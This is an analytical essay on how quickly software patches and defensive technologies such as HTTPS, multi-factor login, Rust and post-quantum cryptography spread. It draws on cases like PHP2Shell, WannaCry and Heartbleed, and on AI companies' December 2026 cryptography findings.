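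Vendors often release patches on a fixed schedule. Microsoft publishes most of its patches once a month and Oracle once a quarter, so a finished patch may wait for the next release date. Open-source patches have to pass through distributors and manufacturers to reach users. In GitHub's 2020 figures, developers typically took 4.4 weeks to find and release a fix, and another ten weeks passed before users got an alert that an update was available.

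Some users never get a fix. Chainguard chose 50 low-risk findings for its first disclosures, and in every case the project had already repaired the flaw in its current version, sometimes years earlier, without requesting a CVE. Security scanners look for known CVEs, so they didn't flag the flaws for people running older versions, though an attacker could still find them by studying the old code. Maintainers usually won't repair those versions either, since they expect users to upgrade.

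### PHP2Shell: many parties and one secret

The steps get harder to coordinate when many organizations depend on the same code. One example is PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. On August 11, 2026, the security firm Calif, working in an OpenAI program called Patch the Planet, reported a flaw deep in the PHP engine. It belonged to a group of flaws, later named PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. According to Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, another security firm, Wiz, sent a report on August 24, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying mistake on September 18, with more ways to attack it.

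PHP's developers fixed every supported version and planned a coordinated release so that the distributors who package PHP for their own users could have the fix ready at the same time. On October 20, the CVE numbers leaked. The developers announced the release and moved it up by a day while distributors were still preparing their packages. Half an hour later, Calif accidentally posted a video of its demonstration attack.

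Chainguard, which had received the fix in confidence as a distributor, published software containing it at 07:41 UTC on October 21, more than six hours before the planned release. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said he had shipped early because attackers were already using exploits. The PHP Foundation called the early release a unilateral break of the embargo and said its team had found no working public exploit.

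The process took 71 days from the first report to the release, within the usual 90-day deadline, but secrecy was its weak point. *The Oracle's Gambit* lists three conditions under which coordinated disclosure protects users: attackers don't know the flaw yet, the developer finishes the patch before anyone else finds the flaw, and working out the flaw from the patch takes long enough for users to update. With PHP2Shell, three groups reported related flaws within 38 days. Lorenc said that after one of the researchers mentioned an upcoming PHP bug, his own team found the same bugs that night with a frontier model. A criminal group with an equally good model could presumably have done the same.

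### The attacker's shorter path

Attackers skip most of these steps. They need a flaw, a target and an exploit that works often enough, and they don't have to worry much if it crashes some machines.

Attackers may not have to find the flaw, since they can work backward from the patch. In the invented scanner library, the repair might be one added line that compares the size of an image with the memory set aside for it. Anyone who reads that line can infer that older versions lack the check, and can build a file with more data than the memory holds. The attacker then has to turn the resulting crash into control of the machine. If the developer publishes only the finished program, attackers can compare the machine code of the old and new versions, which takes more skill than reading the added line.

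This work now takes hours, according to *The Oracle's Gambit*, and GLM-5.3's attack on Firefox showed that an openly available model can do it.

Developers can try to write a patch so that it doesn't reveal the flaw it fixes. They did this in 2008, after the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a basic flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses. Kaminsky also begged other researchers not to speculate about the flaw in public. Moussouris, who helped coordinate the disclosure, recalls that the secret lasted 13 days after the patches came out, until a security company accidentally published it. Such a disguise would probably fail sooner against attackers who could use a model to test many guesses with little effort.

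The best-known measure of attackers' speed is the mean time to exploit, the average number of days from a patch to the first known attack. Google's security division, Mandiant, publishes it in *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which is based on more than 500,000 hours of investigations. The mean was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) quotes figures of minus 1 day for 2024 and minus 7 for 2025, meaning that the first known attack came before the patch on average.

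Even when the mean is minus 7 days, some patches can arrive before the attacks. If attackers exploit two flaws 30 days before the patch and two others 16 days after it, the mean is minus 7 days, but users who patched within two weeks would have been safe from half of the attacks. Attackers can also exploit the same flaw both before and after its patch. In 2025, Mandiant saw at least two groups exploit a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before the patch and three more afterward. The mean also leaves out flaws that nobody exploits. In Mosk's data, attackers used only about 1 percent of published flaws within three months.

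The dates of first exploitation are unreliable. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) collected public evidence on 3,758 exploited flaws. For about two thirds of them, the earliest date was the day a catalog listed the flaw, which may be long after the first attack. In their first attempt, 40 percent of the supposed exploitation dates were actually the days someone published exploit code. Public trackers such as the Zero Day Clock, which measures the time from disclosure to first exploitation, depend on the same kind of evidence.

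### What the repair figures measure

Most figures on repair concern the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's (CISA) catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities. Organizations have more reason to repair these flaws quickly than almost any others, yet Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that they fully repaired only 26 percent of them in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before. Qualys, which sells vulnerability management software, supplied Verizon with repair records and published its own analysis of them. Another security company, Edgescan, gives a mean repair time of 63 days, which is unrelated to Mandiant's figure of 63 days for 2018.

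The published numbers seem to contradict each other, mostly because they start and stop the clock at different moments:

| Source | From | To | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Detection of a CISA-listed flaw | Full repair within an organization | Median 43 days (32 a year earlier) |
| Qualys | Detection of a CISA-listed flaw on one machine | Repair of that machine | Median 9 days, mean 23.6 |
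| Qualys | CISA's listing of the flaw | Repair of one machine | Median 13 days, mean 36.5 |
| Edgescan | Start of the repair period | Repair | Mean 63 days |
| Jibunoh and colleagues | Apparently disclosure of a flaw already under attack | Developer's patch | Median 9 days, mean 34.2 |
| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | First recorded exploitation | First recorded patch, if later | Median 7.6 days |

The last two rows cover only how long developers take to patch flaws, not how long installation takes. Jibunoh and colleagues found that flaws already under attack stay unpatched for a median of 9 days and a mean of 34, ranging from 1 to 834. They define this period loosely, and in a larger dataset developers had patched 71 percent of such flaws on the same day. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's median is based on only 59 flaws. Still, both results suggest that developers usually need a week or two, and occasionally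 far longer, when they know attackers are using a flaw.

Installing fixes takes longer. Qualys' medians cover only machines that were eventually repaired, so they leave out the worst cases. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) cites an older study of flaws of every kind at almost 300 companies. The median repair time was 100 days, and companies took 392 days to repair three quarters of the flaws. Those companies had less reason to hurry than the ones in Qualys' data.

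The median organization had 16 CISA-listed flaws to patch in 2025, up from 11 in 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. Qualys' head of threat research notes in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) that the median time from detection to repair stayed at 9 days even though the number of cases rose by 78 percent. Exploited flaws also became the most common way into a victim's network for the first time in the 19 years of Verizon's report, accounting for 31 percent of breaches, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Verizon's data end in October 2025, so all this happened before anyone had Mythos Preview. If a model helps developers publish twice as many patches, the people who install them will have even more to do.

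### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The US National Security Agency developed EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in how Windows computers share files. Microsoft patched the flaw on March 14, 2017. On April 14, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit, which it had obtained from the agency. WannaCry began spreading on May 12, 59 days after the patch. It encrypted a computer's files, demanded a ransom, and used EternalBlue to copy itself to other machines without anyone clicking on anything. Within days it had infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries.

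Defenders could install the patch 31 days before the EternalBlue exploit became public and 59 days before the WannaCry worm appeared. Many did, and the worm could not use the exploit against their machines. But Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England and led to an estimated 19,000 canceled appointments. The health service's IT body had told hospitals in March and again in April to install the patch. Most of the infected hospital machines ran Windows 7, for which the patch had been available for all 59 days. Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported, got a public patch only after the attack had begun.

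Patching did not stop the WannaCry outbreak, but a British security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, slowed it within hours by registering a web address that the worm checked before it ran.

After that, EternalBlue was widely known among people who ran Windows networks. On June 27, 105 days after the patch, another worm, NotPetya, used it and caused heavy losses at companies such as the shipping firm Maersk. NotPetya got into many networks through a hijacked update of Ukrainian accounting software. It then spread through EternalBlue and through passwords it collected from infected computers. With an administrator's password it could take over patched machines too, so a patched computer was still at risk while others on its network were vulnerable.

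### Heartbleed's patching curve

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that many websites use to encrypt traffic. An attacker could ask a server for more data than it should return and receive pieces of its memory, sometimes including passwords or the secret key that proves the site's identity. A Google researcher reported the flaw at the start of April 2014, and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently within days. OpenSSL released the fix on April 7.

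In *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), Durumeric, Li and colleagues measured the response to the Heartbleed flaw by scanning the internet repeatedly. They estimated that between 24 and 55 percent of the encrypted sites among the world's million most popular were initially vulnerable. Attackers started trying to exploit the flaw less than a day after it was disclosed. The 100 most popular sites had all installed the fix within 48 hours, but 11 percent of the encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable at that point. Patching leveled off after about two weeks, and almost two months after disclosure 3 percent were still vulnerable.

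Most of the sites that patched did so in the first few days, and few others followed over the next six weeks. The researchers then wrote to the operators of systems that were still vulnerable, and those operators patched 47 percent more often than a comparison group that had not yet received a message. In January 2017, nearly three years after the fix was released, the search engine Shodan still found about 200,000 vulnerable systems online.

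Installing the patch was not enough either, because an attacker might already have stolen a site's secret key. Only about 10 percent of the sites that were vulnerable after 48 hours replaced their security certificates within the next month, and 14 percent of the sites that did kept the old key.

### Browsers and hospital scanners

Heartbleed was easy to patch in one respect, because professionals run most web servers and can update them remotely. Browsers are even easier to update, because one company writes the patch, tests it and sends it straight to users. Chrome downloads updates in the background and installs them at the next restart, and since 2023 Google has normally shipped security fixes every week. A fix still becomes public in the source code before the updated browser is released, a gap that GLM-5.3 exploited in Firefox, but the gap lasts only days or weeks.

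Repairs for a hospital scanner or a factory controller have to go through the manufacturer, which must also show that the equipment still works safely. The owner then has to wait to install them until the machine can be switched off, and a plant that runs day and night may plan only one or two shutdowns a year. Warnings about flaws also arrive late. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy mention that manufacturers of industrial control systems keep adding flaws in suppliers' components to the same security notice for years.

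Ee and Kraprayoon add that hospitals, utilities and ports compete for scarce security staff with richer employers such as banks. They think such organizations long got by because skilled attackers were few and had better targets, which could change as AI makes attacks cheaper. Attackers don't always rely on unpatched flaws, though. In Verizon's data, 20 percent of healthcare breaches and 38 percent of manufacturing breaches started with an exploited flaw, and many attackers got into hospitals with deceptive messages or stolen passwords.

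Office equipment can also be slow to patch. Attackers exploited a flaw in Cisco's network device software 30 days before its disclosure in 2023, and organizations took a median of 232 days to fix it, according to Qualys. For a flaw in ActiveMQ, a program that passes messages between other programs, the median was 530 days. Installing such a patch can interrupt everything that depends on the device or program, and it's often unclear who is responsible.

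### Why the tail can decide the outcome

Qualys followed 527 million cases in its 2025 data, where a case is one CISA-listed flaw on one machine, and measured how many were still open after CISA had listed the flaw:

| Days after listing | Still open, 2024 | Still open, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 5.1% | 9.0% |

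In 2025, organizations closed about two thirds of the cases within four weeks. The open share fell by only 4.4 percentage points in the second half of the year. The 9 percent still open at the end amounted to about 47 million cases. Flaws that CISA listed late in the period were observed for less time, so the last figures are less certain than the first.

A simple model shows why this shape matters. Suppose a share $q$ of machines never gets the patch, and the number of other unpatched machines halves every $h$ days. The share still open after $t$ days is then

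$$U(t) = q + (1-q)\,2^{-t/h}.$$

Suppose one group of machines has a fast start and a long tail ($h = 9$, $q = 0.09$), and another has a slow start and no tail ($h = 30$, $q = 0$). After 28 days, 20 percent of the fast group is still open, compared with 52 percent of the slow group. On day 59, when WannaCry struck, the figures would be 10 and 26 percent. The two groups are level at about day 104, and by day 140 the fast group still has 9 percent open while the slow group has 4 percent. The median is therefore a good guide to a defender's exposure in the first weeks, but if defenders have a head start of several months, an attacker who then gets the capability will find the machines in the tail still open.

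A small tail can also expose many organizations. If each machine has a probability $U$ of being unpatched, independently of the others, the chance that a network of $n$ machines contains at least one is

$$1-(1-U)^n.$$

With $U = 0.09$ and 20 machines, the chance that at least one is unpatched is 85 percent. The real figure is probably lower, because neglected machines tend to be in the same badly run networks. But the calculation explains how Qualys can find that organizations eventually closed 91 percent of cases while Verizon finds that they fully repaired only 26 percent of flaws. An organization has fully repaired a flaw only when it has patched every machine, and one unpatched machine may be enough for a worm like NotPetya.

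The 2025 curve gives a rough estimate of how many machines defenders could have patched during the 140-day lead of 2026. If a patch had been ready on the first day, organizations would have installed it on a little over 80 percent of the affected machines by the end. If the patch had taken 71 days, as with PHP2Shell, they would have had 69 days left and reached about three quarters. Both figures are probably optimistic for ordinary flaws, because the curve is based on flaws that CISA had publicly listed as already under attack and on Qualys customers, who pay somebody to look for unpatched machines.

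Measured patch coverage levels off over time, and in 2025 even a year's lead would have been too short to reach 95 percent. *The Oracle's Gambit* assumes instead that coverage grows by the same amount in every round until it reaches 100 percent, so that a long enough head start always lets defenders finish. A few more weeks help a great deal just after a patch comes out, but most machines still vulnerable after six months need something else, such as a replacement or a separate network that attackers can't easily reach.

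## How quickly new defensive technologies spread

A patch removes one flaw, but some technologies give more lasting protection by defeating a whole kind of attack. Encrypting web traffic keeps strangers on the same Wi-Fi network from reading it, and some programming languages rule out the kind of memory error in the invented scanner library. Such technologies take years to spread. Organizations install a patch fastest in the first days after its release, but they adopt a new technology slowly at first, faster when large vendors build it into their products, and slowly again when only the hardest cases remain.

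### The arithmetic of an S-curve

The usual model for this pattern is the logistic curve, which looks like a stretched letter S. If $s(t)$ is the share of systems that have the technology at time $t$, then

$$s(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}}.$$

Here $t_0$ is the moment when half of the systems have it, and $k$ sets the speed. The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the ratio of systems with the technology to systems without it:

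$$\frac{s}{1-s} = e^{k(t-t_0)}.$$

The odds grow by the same percentage every year. They are 1 to 9 when the share is 10 percent and 9 to 1 when it is 90 percent, which is an 81-fold increase. If the rise takes a time $T$, then $e^{kT} = 81$, so

$$T = \frac{\ln 81}{k} \approx \frac{4.39}{k}.$$

If a technology takes eight years to make this rise, $k$ is about 0.55 per year, and the odds grow by a factor of about 1.32 in six months. During a six-month head start, adoption would rise from 10 percent of systems to 12.8 percent, a gain of about 3 percentage points. Starting from 50 percent, it would reach 56.8 percent, a gain of about 7 points, and starting from 90 percent it would gain only about 2 points.

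Defenders get these gains without adopting the technology any faster, because the attackers arrive six months later. If a warning doubles $k$ during those six months, the gain rises to about 6 percentage points from a base of 10 percent and 13 points from a base of 50 percent. The benefit of a head start for a technology that spreads slowly therefore depends mostly on how far it had already spread when the head start began.

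Real adoption is less smooth than the curve. It can jump when one big company changes a setting, and it can stall well short of 100 percent. Nobody can tell from early data how fast adoption will be in the middle part of the curve.

### How defenders reacted to earlier attack tools

Security specialists have worried before about tools that give anyone an expert's skills. In April 1995, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that searched a network from the outside for known weaknesses. Newspapers predicted a wave of break-ins. Defenders had some warning because the two men had announced the release in advance, and programs that could detect a SATAN scan soon appeared. But in December 1996, Farmer published a survey of about 1,700 prominent sites, including banks, newspapers and government agencies, and about two thirds had serious weaknesses, roughly twice the rate in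 a random sample. Their operators had had twenty months to scan their own networks with SATAN, but many had evidently not fixed the weaknesses it could find.

Metasploit, which the researcher HD Moore released in 2003, went further by collecting working exploits in one free program. Someone who couldn't write an exploit could now pick one from a list. Security testers also adopted it, and it became a standard tool for checking one's own defenses. Operating system makers had to provide the protection against the memory errors behind many of those exploits. Microsoft added a barrier against running data as code to Windows XP in 2004, and in 2007 it released Windows Vista, which also shuffles the memory addresses that an exploit relies on. Metasploit was at most one reason for these changes, since the Blaster worm had embarrassed Microsoft in August 2003. Windows XP never got the address shuffling,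 and it still ran on more than a quarter of desktop computers, by common estimates, when Microsoft stopped supporting it in April 2014.

Firesheep, an add-on for the Firefox browser, is the clearest case of a tool that changed what defenders did. In 2010, many websites encrypted the login page but sent everything else unencrypted, including the session identifier, which shows the site which user is behind the browser. Anyone on the same public Wi-Fi network could copy the identifier and take over the account. Firesheep made this easy for people with no technical skill. Esguerra, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, explained that the real fix was for sites to encrypt the whole visit with HTTPS.

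Specialists already knew about the weakness. Krebs on Security (2010) called Firesheep a reminder of basic precautions and objected to press reports of a new threat. Eric Butler, who created the tool, wrote in codebutler's *Firesheep, a day later* that he had found earlier articles on the same problem, but people had mostly ignored them. Firesheep became one of the top ten trending Google searches in the United States within a day.

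Facebook offered HTTPS as an option in January 2011, three months after Firesheep, and Twitter followed in March. Dark Reading's *New 'Always use HTTPS' setting the next step toward default HTTPS* linked the pressure on both companies to the tool. But users had to find the setting and turn it on, and a year after Firesheep, WirelessMoves' *Facebook Still Not Safe By Default* said few people had probably done so. Twitter made HTTPS the default for everyone in February 2012, as iTnews' *Twitter now HTTPS by default* reported, and Facebook finished the change in July 2013. Google had already made HTTPS the default for Gmail in January 2010, yet Twitter and Facebook, two rich companies under public pressure, took 16 and 33 months after Firesheep to protect all of their users.

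A *fuzzer* automatically feeds a program huge numbers of slightly altered inputs and records which ones make it crash. Barton Miller's group at the University of Wisconsin published the idea in 1990, but mostly specialists used it for the next two decades. In 2013 Michał Zalewski, a Google engineer, released AFL, which keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the program and alters those further. It was free and needed little setup, so attackers and defenders could both find flaws much faster. Google added syzkaller, a fuzzer for operating system kernels, in 2015. In December 2016, partly in response to Heartbleed, it started OSS-Fuzz, which continuously tests open-source projects on Google's computers for free.

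By May 2025, OSS-Fuzz had helped about 1,000 projects find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities. Defenders did well because Google paid for the computing and ran the tests for all the projects, often catching mistakes soon after a developer made them. Attackers could run the same fuzzers but had to wait for the code to appear. But OSS-Fuzz launched 32 months after Heartbleed was disclosed, and the fuzzer syzkaller has kept finding errors in the Linux kernel faster than its developers fix them, leaving hundreds of reports open.

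### Encrypted web traffic

Although browsers had supported HTTPS since the mid-1990s, it was still uncommon years after Firesheep, except on the few sites whose weak security Firesheep had publicized. According to PPC Land's *Chrome enforces secure connections by default in October 2026*, 30 to 45 percent of page visits in Chrome used HTTPS in 2015, depending on the type of device, and 95 to 99 percent did around 2020. Google's *Here's to more HTTPS on the web!* (2016) reports that desktop users loaded more than half of their pages in Chrome over HTTPS by November 2016.

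Fitting the logistic curve to the two ends of that rise suggests that HTTPS would take four to seven years to go from 10 to 90 percent adoption, depending on which ends of the ranges one uses. HTTPS is therefore a fast case, but only if one excludes the 20 years it took to reach about a third.

Several things changed shortly before the steep rise. Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 showed how much unencrypted traffic intelligence agencies were collecting. Site owners used to have to buy a certificate, the digital document that proves a site's identity, and renew it by hand. Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for millions of websites, began offering free certificates in 2014, and the nonprofit Let's Encrypt followed in late 2015 with free certificates that software could renew automatically. From July 2018, Chrome labeled every unencrypted page "Not secure".

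The HTTPS share has hardly moved since 2020. TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) found that 98.6 percent of human requests to Cloudflare used HTTPS in June and July 2026, compared with 86.8 percent in China. TechnologyChecker's own survey in March had found 283,317 domains with a faulty certificate. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) announced that from October 2026 Chrome would ask users for permission before their first visit to any public site without HTTPS. Some 16 years after Firesheep, a browser maker was still using its defaults to move the last few percent of traffic to HTTPS.

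### Logins and programming languages

Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone. It stops most attacks that use stolen passwords, and large companies have offered it free for years. Google opened it to all users in 2011, but in January 2018 one of its engineers said that fewer than 10 percent of active accounts used it. At Twitter, the figure was 2.6 percent in the second half of 2021.

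Adoption of two-factor authentication was much higher when companies stopped leaving the choice to users. Google turned it on for more than 150 million people in late 2021 and reported that break-ins among those accounts fell by half. At GitHub, 16.5 percent of active users had it in May 2022. GitHub then required it of people who contribute code, and by the end of 2023 about 95 percent of the contributors who had received the requirement had complied. The two percentages refer to different groups, but voluntary adoption following an S-curve could not plausibly have risen that far in 20 months.

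A fake website can trick people into entering a login code as well as a password. *Passkeys* avoid this by replacing the password with a cryptographic key that stays in the user's device or account and works only on the genuine site. Apple, Google and Microsoft agreed in May 2022 to support passkeys across their products, and by December 2024 people had used them with more than 800 million Google accounts. But most services keep the password as a fallback, so an attacker can often target the password instead. The number of accounts with passkeys therefore overstates how many are safe from password theft.

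New programming languages spread even more slowly, because nobody can rewrite an operating system in a few years. Beginning in 2021, Google's Android developers wrote more and more of the new low-level code in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors, and left most of the old code alone. Memory errors accounted for 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, 24 percent in 2024 and less than 20 percent in 2025. The share fell this quickly because most memory errors are in recent code, and developers gradually find and repair those in the old code.

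Google's result with Android is one of the most encouraging in software security, but it took six years at a company that controls the whole code base and has plenty of engineers. It also measures newly found flaws, and phone owners benefit only when they get a phone or an update that contains the new code. A small maintainer of an image library written in C has neither Google's staff nor a reason to rewrite it from scratch.

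### The post-quantum migration before December 2026

Web encryption, passkeys and software updates depend on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret over a connection that others can read and lets a computer prove its identity. The common methods, RSA and elliptic curves, rely on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. *Post-quantum cryptography* replaces them with methods based on other problems. The US standards institute NIST published its first final post-quantum standards in August 2024, after an eight-year evaluation.

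The switch has two parts, which have advanced at very different speeds. *Key agreement* creates the secret that protects a connection. It is the more urgent part because spies can record traffic now and decrypt it once they are able to. *Authentication* uses signatures and certificates to prove that the browser has reached the right site.

| What has switched | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Key agreement in human traffic to Cloudflare | Start of 2025 | 29% |
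| Key agreement in human traffic to Cloudflare | End of 2025 | 52% |
| Key agreement in human traffic to Cloudflare | April 2026 | Over 65% |
| Key agreement in human traffic to Cloudflare | September 2026 | About 70% |
| Key agreement in human traffic to Cloudflare | December 2026 | 73% |
| Default key agreement on popular domains | July 2025 | 31% |
| Default key agreement on popular domains | November 2025 | 47% |
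| Default key agreement on popular domains | March 2026 | 49% |
| Key agreement on the servers of Cloudflare's customers | September 2026 | About 15% |
| Signatures on popular domains | March 2026 | 0% |

The traffic figures all come from Cloudflare. InfoQ (2025) reports them for the start of 2025, and heise online's *Cloudflare Report* for the end of that year. From January 2025 to December 2026, they fit a logistic curve that rises from 10 to 90 percent in about four and a half years, which matches HTTPS when it was spreading fastest. Growth has been slower since April 2026, and at that rate the same rise would take almost eight years. Cloudflare had turned the technology on for all its sites in October 2022, and heise online attributes the jump in 2025 to browser updates that let visitors use it.

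These percentages count visits, so a few busy sites can dominate them. A visitor's connection may also end at Cloudflare, which then opens a second connection to the site's own server. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) warns that subtracting 15 from 70 percent does not give the share of visits that lose their protection on the second connection, because the 15 percent figure counts each server once, however busy it is. That figure does show that most of the site owners had not yet updated their own servers.

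In *Mind the Gap*, Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues (2026) measured who had made the change. They contacted the world's million most popular domains from 11 locations worldwide in July 2025, November 2025 and March 2026, and recorded which method each server chose. The domain figures in the table cover the 684,494 that completed a modern connection every time. Many of the others run software too old for post-quantum methods, so the share of the full million using them in March 2026 was below 49 percent, though at least a third.

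Adoption of post-quantum key agreement rose by 16 percentage points between the first two rounds of measurement and by less than 2 between the next two. This seems to reflect companies turning it on for many domains at once more than gradual adoption. About 94 percent of the domains that had it got it from a provider that manages their connections, and Cloudflare and Fastly accounted for nearly 70 percent. More than three quarters of provider-managed domains had it, compared with fewer than a tenth of those whose owners seem to run their own servers. Adoption was 51 percent among hospitals and other health services and 38 percent among government sites.

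The move to post-quantum authentication had barely started. Ivezic's *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (2026) reports that the research organization MITRE likewise finds that products with post-quantum key agreement are shipping while signatures lag. Post-quantum signatures are much larger, and a site may have to send several when a browser connects. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) describes a way to send less data. The authority that issues certificates puts many sites' records into a shared log and signs the log as a whole, so each site sends only a short proof that its record is in the log. Cloudflare aims to be ready to issue such certificates by the end of March 2027, but it still needs approval before Chrome will trust them.

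### The findings of December 2026

On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to speed up the migration to post-quantum cryptography at once, for a reason unrelated to quantum computers. Its advisory, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), said that leading AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged everyone to switch as soon as possible. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, whom the government had briefed, advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. US and British officials said there was no immediate threat.

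On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. NIST's post-quantum standards don't share these weaknesses. The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models. They are keeping their methods and the exact dates of discovery secret, and adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

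The companies are staggering the release of a discovery as well as a model. A patch can't fix the underlying mathematics, so defenders can use the time only to replace the old methods. Restriction also can't protect traffic that someone recorded before the switch. If attackers eventually learn to break the old key agreement, they can read those recordings no matter how quickly everyone migrates now.

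The public warning also helps rival laboratories, which now know that there is something to find and can infer from Prince's remark where to look. A hint had been enough for Lorenc's team to find the PHP2Shell bugs. But without the warning, thousands of organizations would have kept to their old schedules. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries; if she is right, defenders need the warning anyway.

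Whether a six-month head start is long enough depends on which part of the post-quantum migration is considered, key agreement or signatures. Six more months would raise the share of Cloudflare's traffic using post-quantum key agreement from 73 percent to about 78 percent at the slower growth rate since April, or 82 percent at the average rate since January 2025. Post-quantum signatures are starting from zero, and six months may produce little more than a first batch of certificates. An attacker who could forge a site's classical signature could impersonate the site during a live connection, even if the browser uses post-quantum key agreement.

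Anthropic's and OpenAI's migration schedules are probably close to the best case, because both companies know exactly what the weakness is and have the strongest models to help them. They had planned to take several years but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, up to seven months after the public warning, with critical systems done earlier. Cloudflare (2026), which began preparing in 2019, moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027. In July, open-weight models were four to seven months behind the strongest models on hacking tasks. Nobody has published a comparable figure for cryptography, but a similar lag would leave little or no margin even for Anthropic and OpenAI.

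Luckily, the replacement already existed. In July, before the disclosures, the cryptographer Matthew Green remarked that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking cryptography, because the world was already moving to new algorithms and still testing others (quoted in Willison, 2026). Fear of quantum computers had already pushed adoption of new key agreement algorithms well past the middle of the S-curve. If the same warning had come in 2021, defenders would have started with almost no adoption and no finished standard.

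### Why some defenses spread faster than others

In most of the fast cases, a few companies could act on behalf of everyone else. Browser makers and Cloudflare could change the web's encryption without asking each user, and Google could run OSS-Fuzz for a thousand projects. Wickramasinghe and colleagues compared countries that want the migration finished by 2030 or 2031 with countries that have later deadlines. Adoption was lower in the countries with earlier deadlines, at 32.4 percent against 45.7 percent. But it was about 94 percent in both groups among domains that Cloudflare hosts, and below 10 percent in both among domains that owners seem to run themselves. The difference between the groups came mostly from how many of their sites rely on large providers.

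Low expense and overhead can help a defense spread, but they aren't always enough. HTTPS use rose steeply just after free certificates became available, which suggests that money and effort had been holding site owners back. Post-quantum key agreement adds only roughly 2,300 bytes to each new connection and, at the median, no measurable delay, yet most owners who manage their own servers still haven't turned it on. They may not know that it exists, or they may run old software that they are afraid to change. *Nearly half of enterprises have no one leading PQC migration* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey in which nearly half of the companies had put nobody in charge of the move to post-quantum cryptography. Axiad, the security firm behind the survey, sells login products and has an interest in showing that companies are unprepared, but the result is consistent with the low adoption measured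 on servers.

Government deadlines had little visible effect by March 2026, which isn't surprising because they were still four to nine years away. GitHub, by contrast, required contributors to comply within weeks or lose access. An American executive order now sets a 2030 deadline for the migration to post-quantum encryption, according to Cloudflare Radar's *Post-quantum encryption adoption from AS14466*. A requirement for operators of US national security systems takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*), so 2027 should show whether a close and binding deadline has more effect.

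Visible harm can speed the spread of a defense when the people who see the harm can also fix it. Firesheep let anyone watch a stranger's account being taken over, and the affected companies could fix this by changing their own servers. Most of the weaknesses that SATAN could find were invisible to the public, and thousands of administrators had to repair them. The findings of December 2026 are also invisible, because the companies are keeping the details secret. Secrecy keeps attackers from using the discovery, but it also prevents anyone from demonstrating the danger to a skeptical hospital director, as Butler demonstrated account takeovers with a laptop in a café.

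### Whether AI speeds up adoption

In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes the letter's more hopeful claim that AI already gives defenders new ways to fix weaknesses that had built up for years, if they use the "defenders' window".

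Many defenders use some kind of AI. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, 77 percent of organizations said they had adopted it for security. The most common use, at 52 percent, was detecting deceptive emails, and more than half named a lack of knowledge or skills as an obstacle. When ISC2, a professional association, asked a stricter question in mid-2025, only 30 percent of security staff said their teams had built AI tools into their work. Either figure would put AI security tools on the steep part of an S-curve. But a filter for deceptive emails doesn't replace an old signature method or rewrite a C library. By June 2026, the strongest models for finding flaws had reached only about 200 organizations through Project Glasswing.

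AI should help most with the laborious parts of a migration. A model can search millions of lines of code for places that use RSA, translate old C code into Rust, and write the tests for both. Once a company has decided to migrate, this work takes up much of the schedule, and AI's help with it may partly explain why Anthropic and OpenAI think they can finish so soon. So far, though, the only evidence for faster migration is new deadlines, and it is too early to know whether anyone will meet them.

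Older kinds of automation give some reason for doubt. Software that renews certificates automatically has been free for about a decade, and it would make the switch to new signatures much easier. Yet *State of Crypto Agility 2026* (Ivezic, 2026) reports a survey by the certificate seller Sectigo in which only 4 percent of organizations had fully automated certificate management. In the same survey, 38 percent said they had fully assessed their exposure to quantum attacks, compared with 14 percent in a different sample a year earlier. Organizations seem to have become much quicker at studying the problem than at changing their systems.

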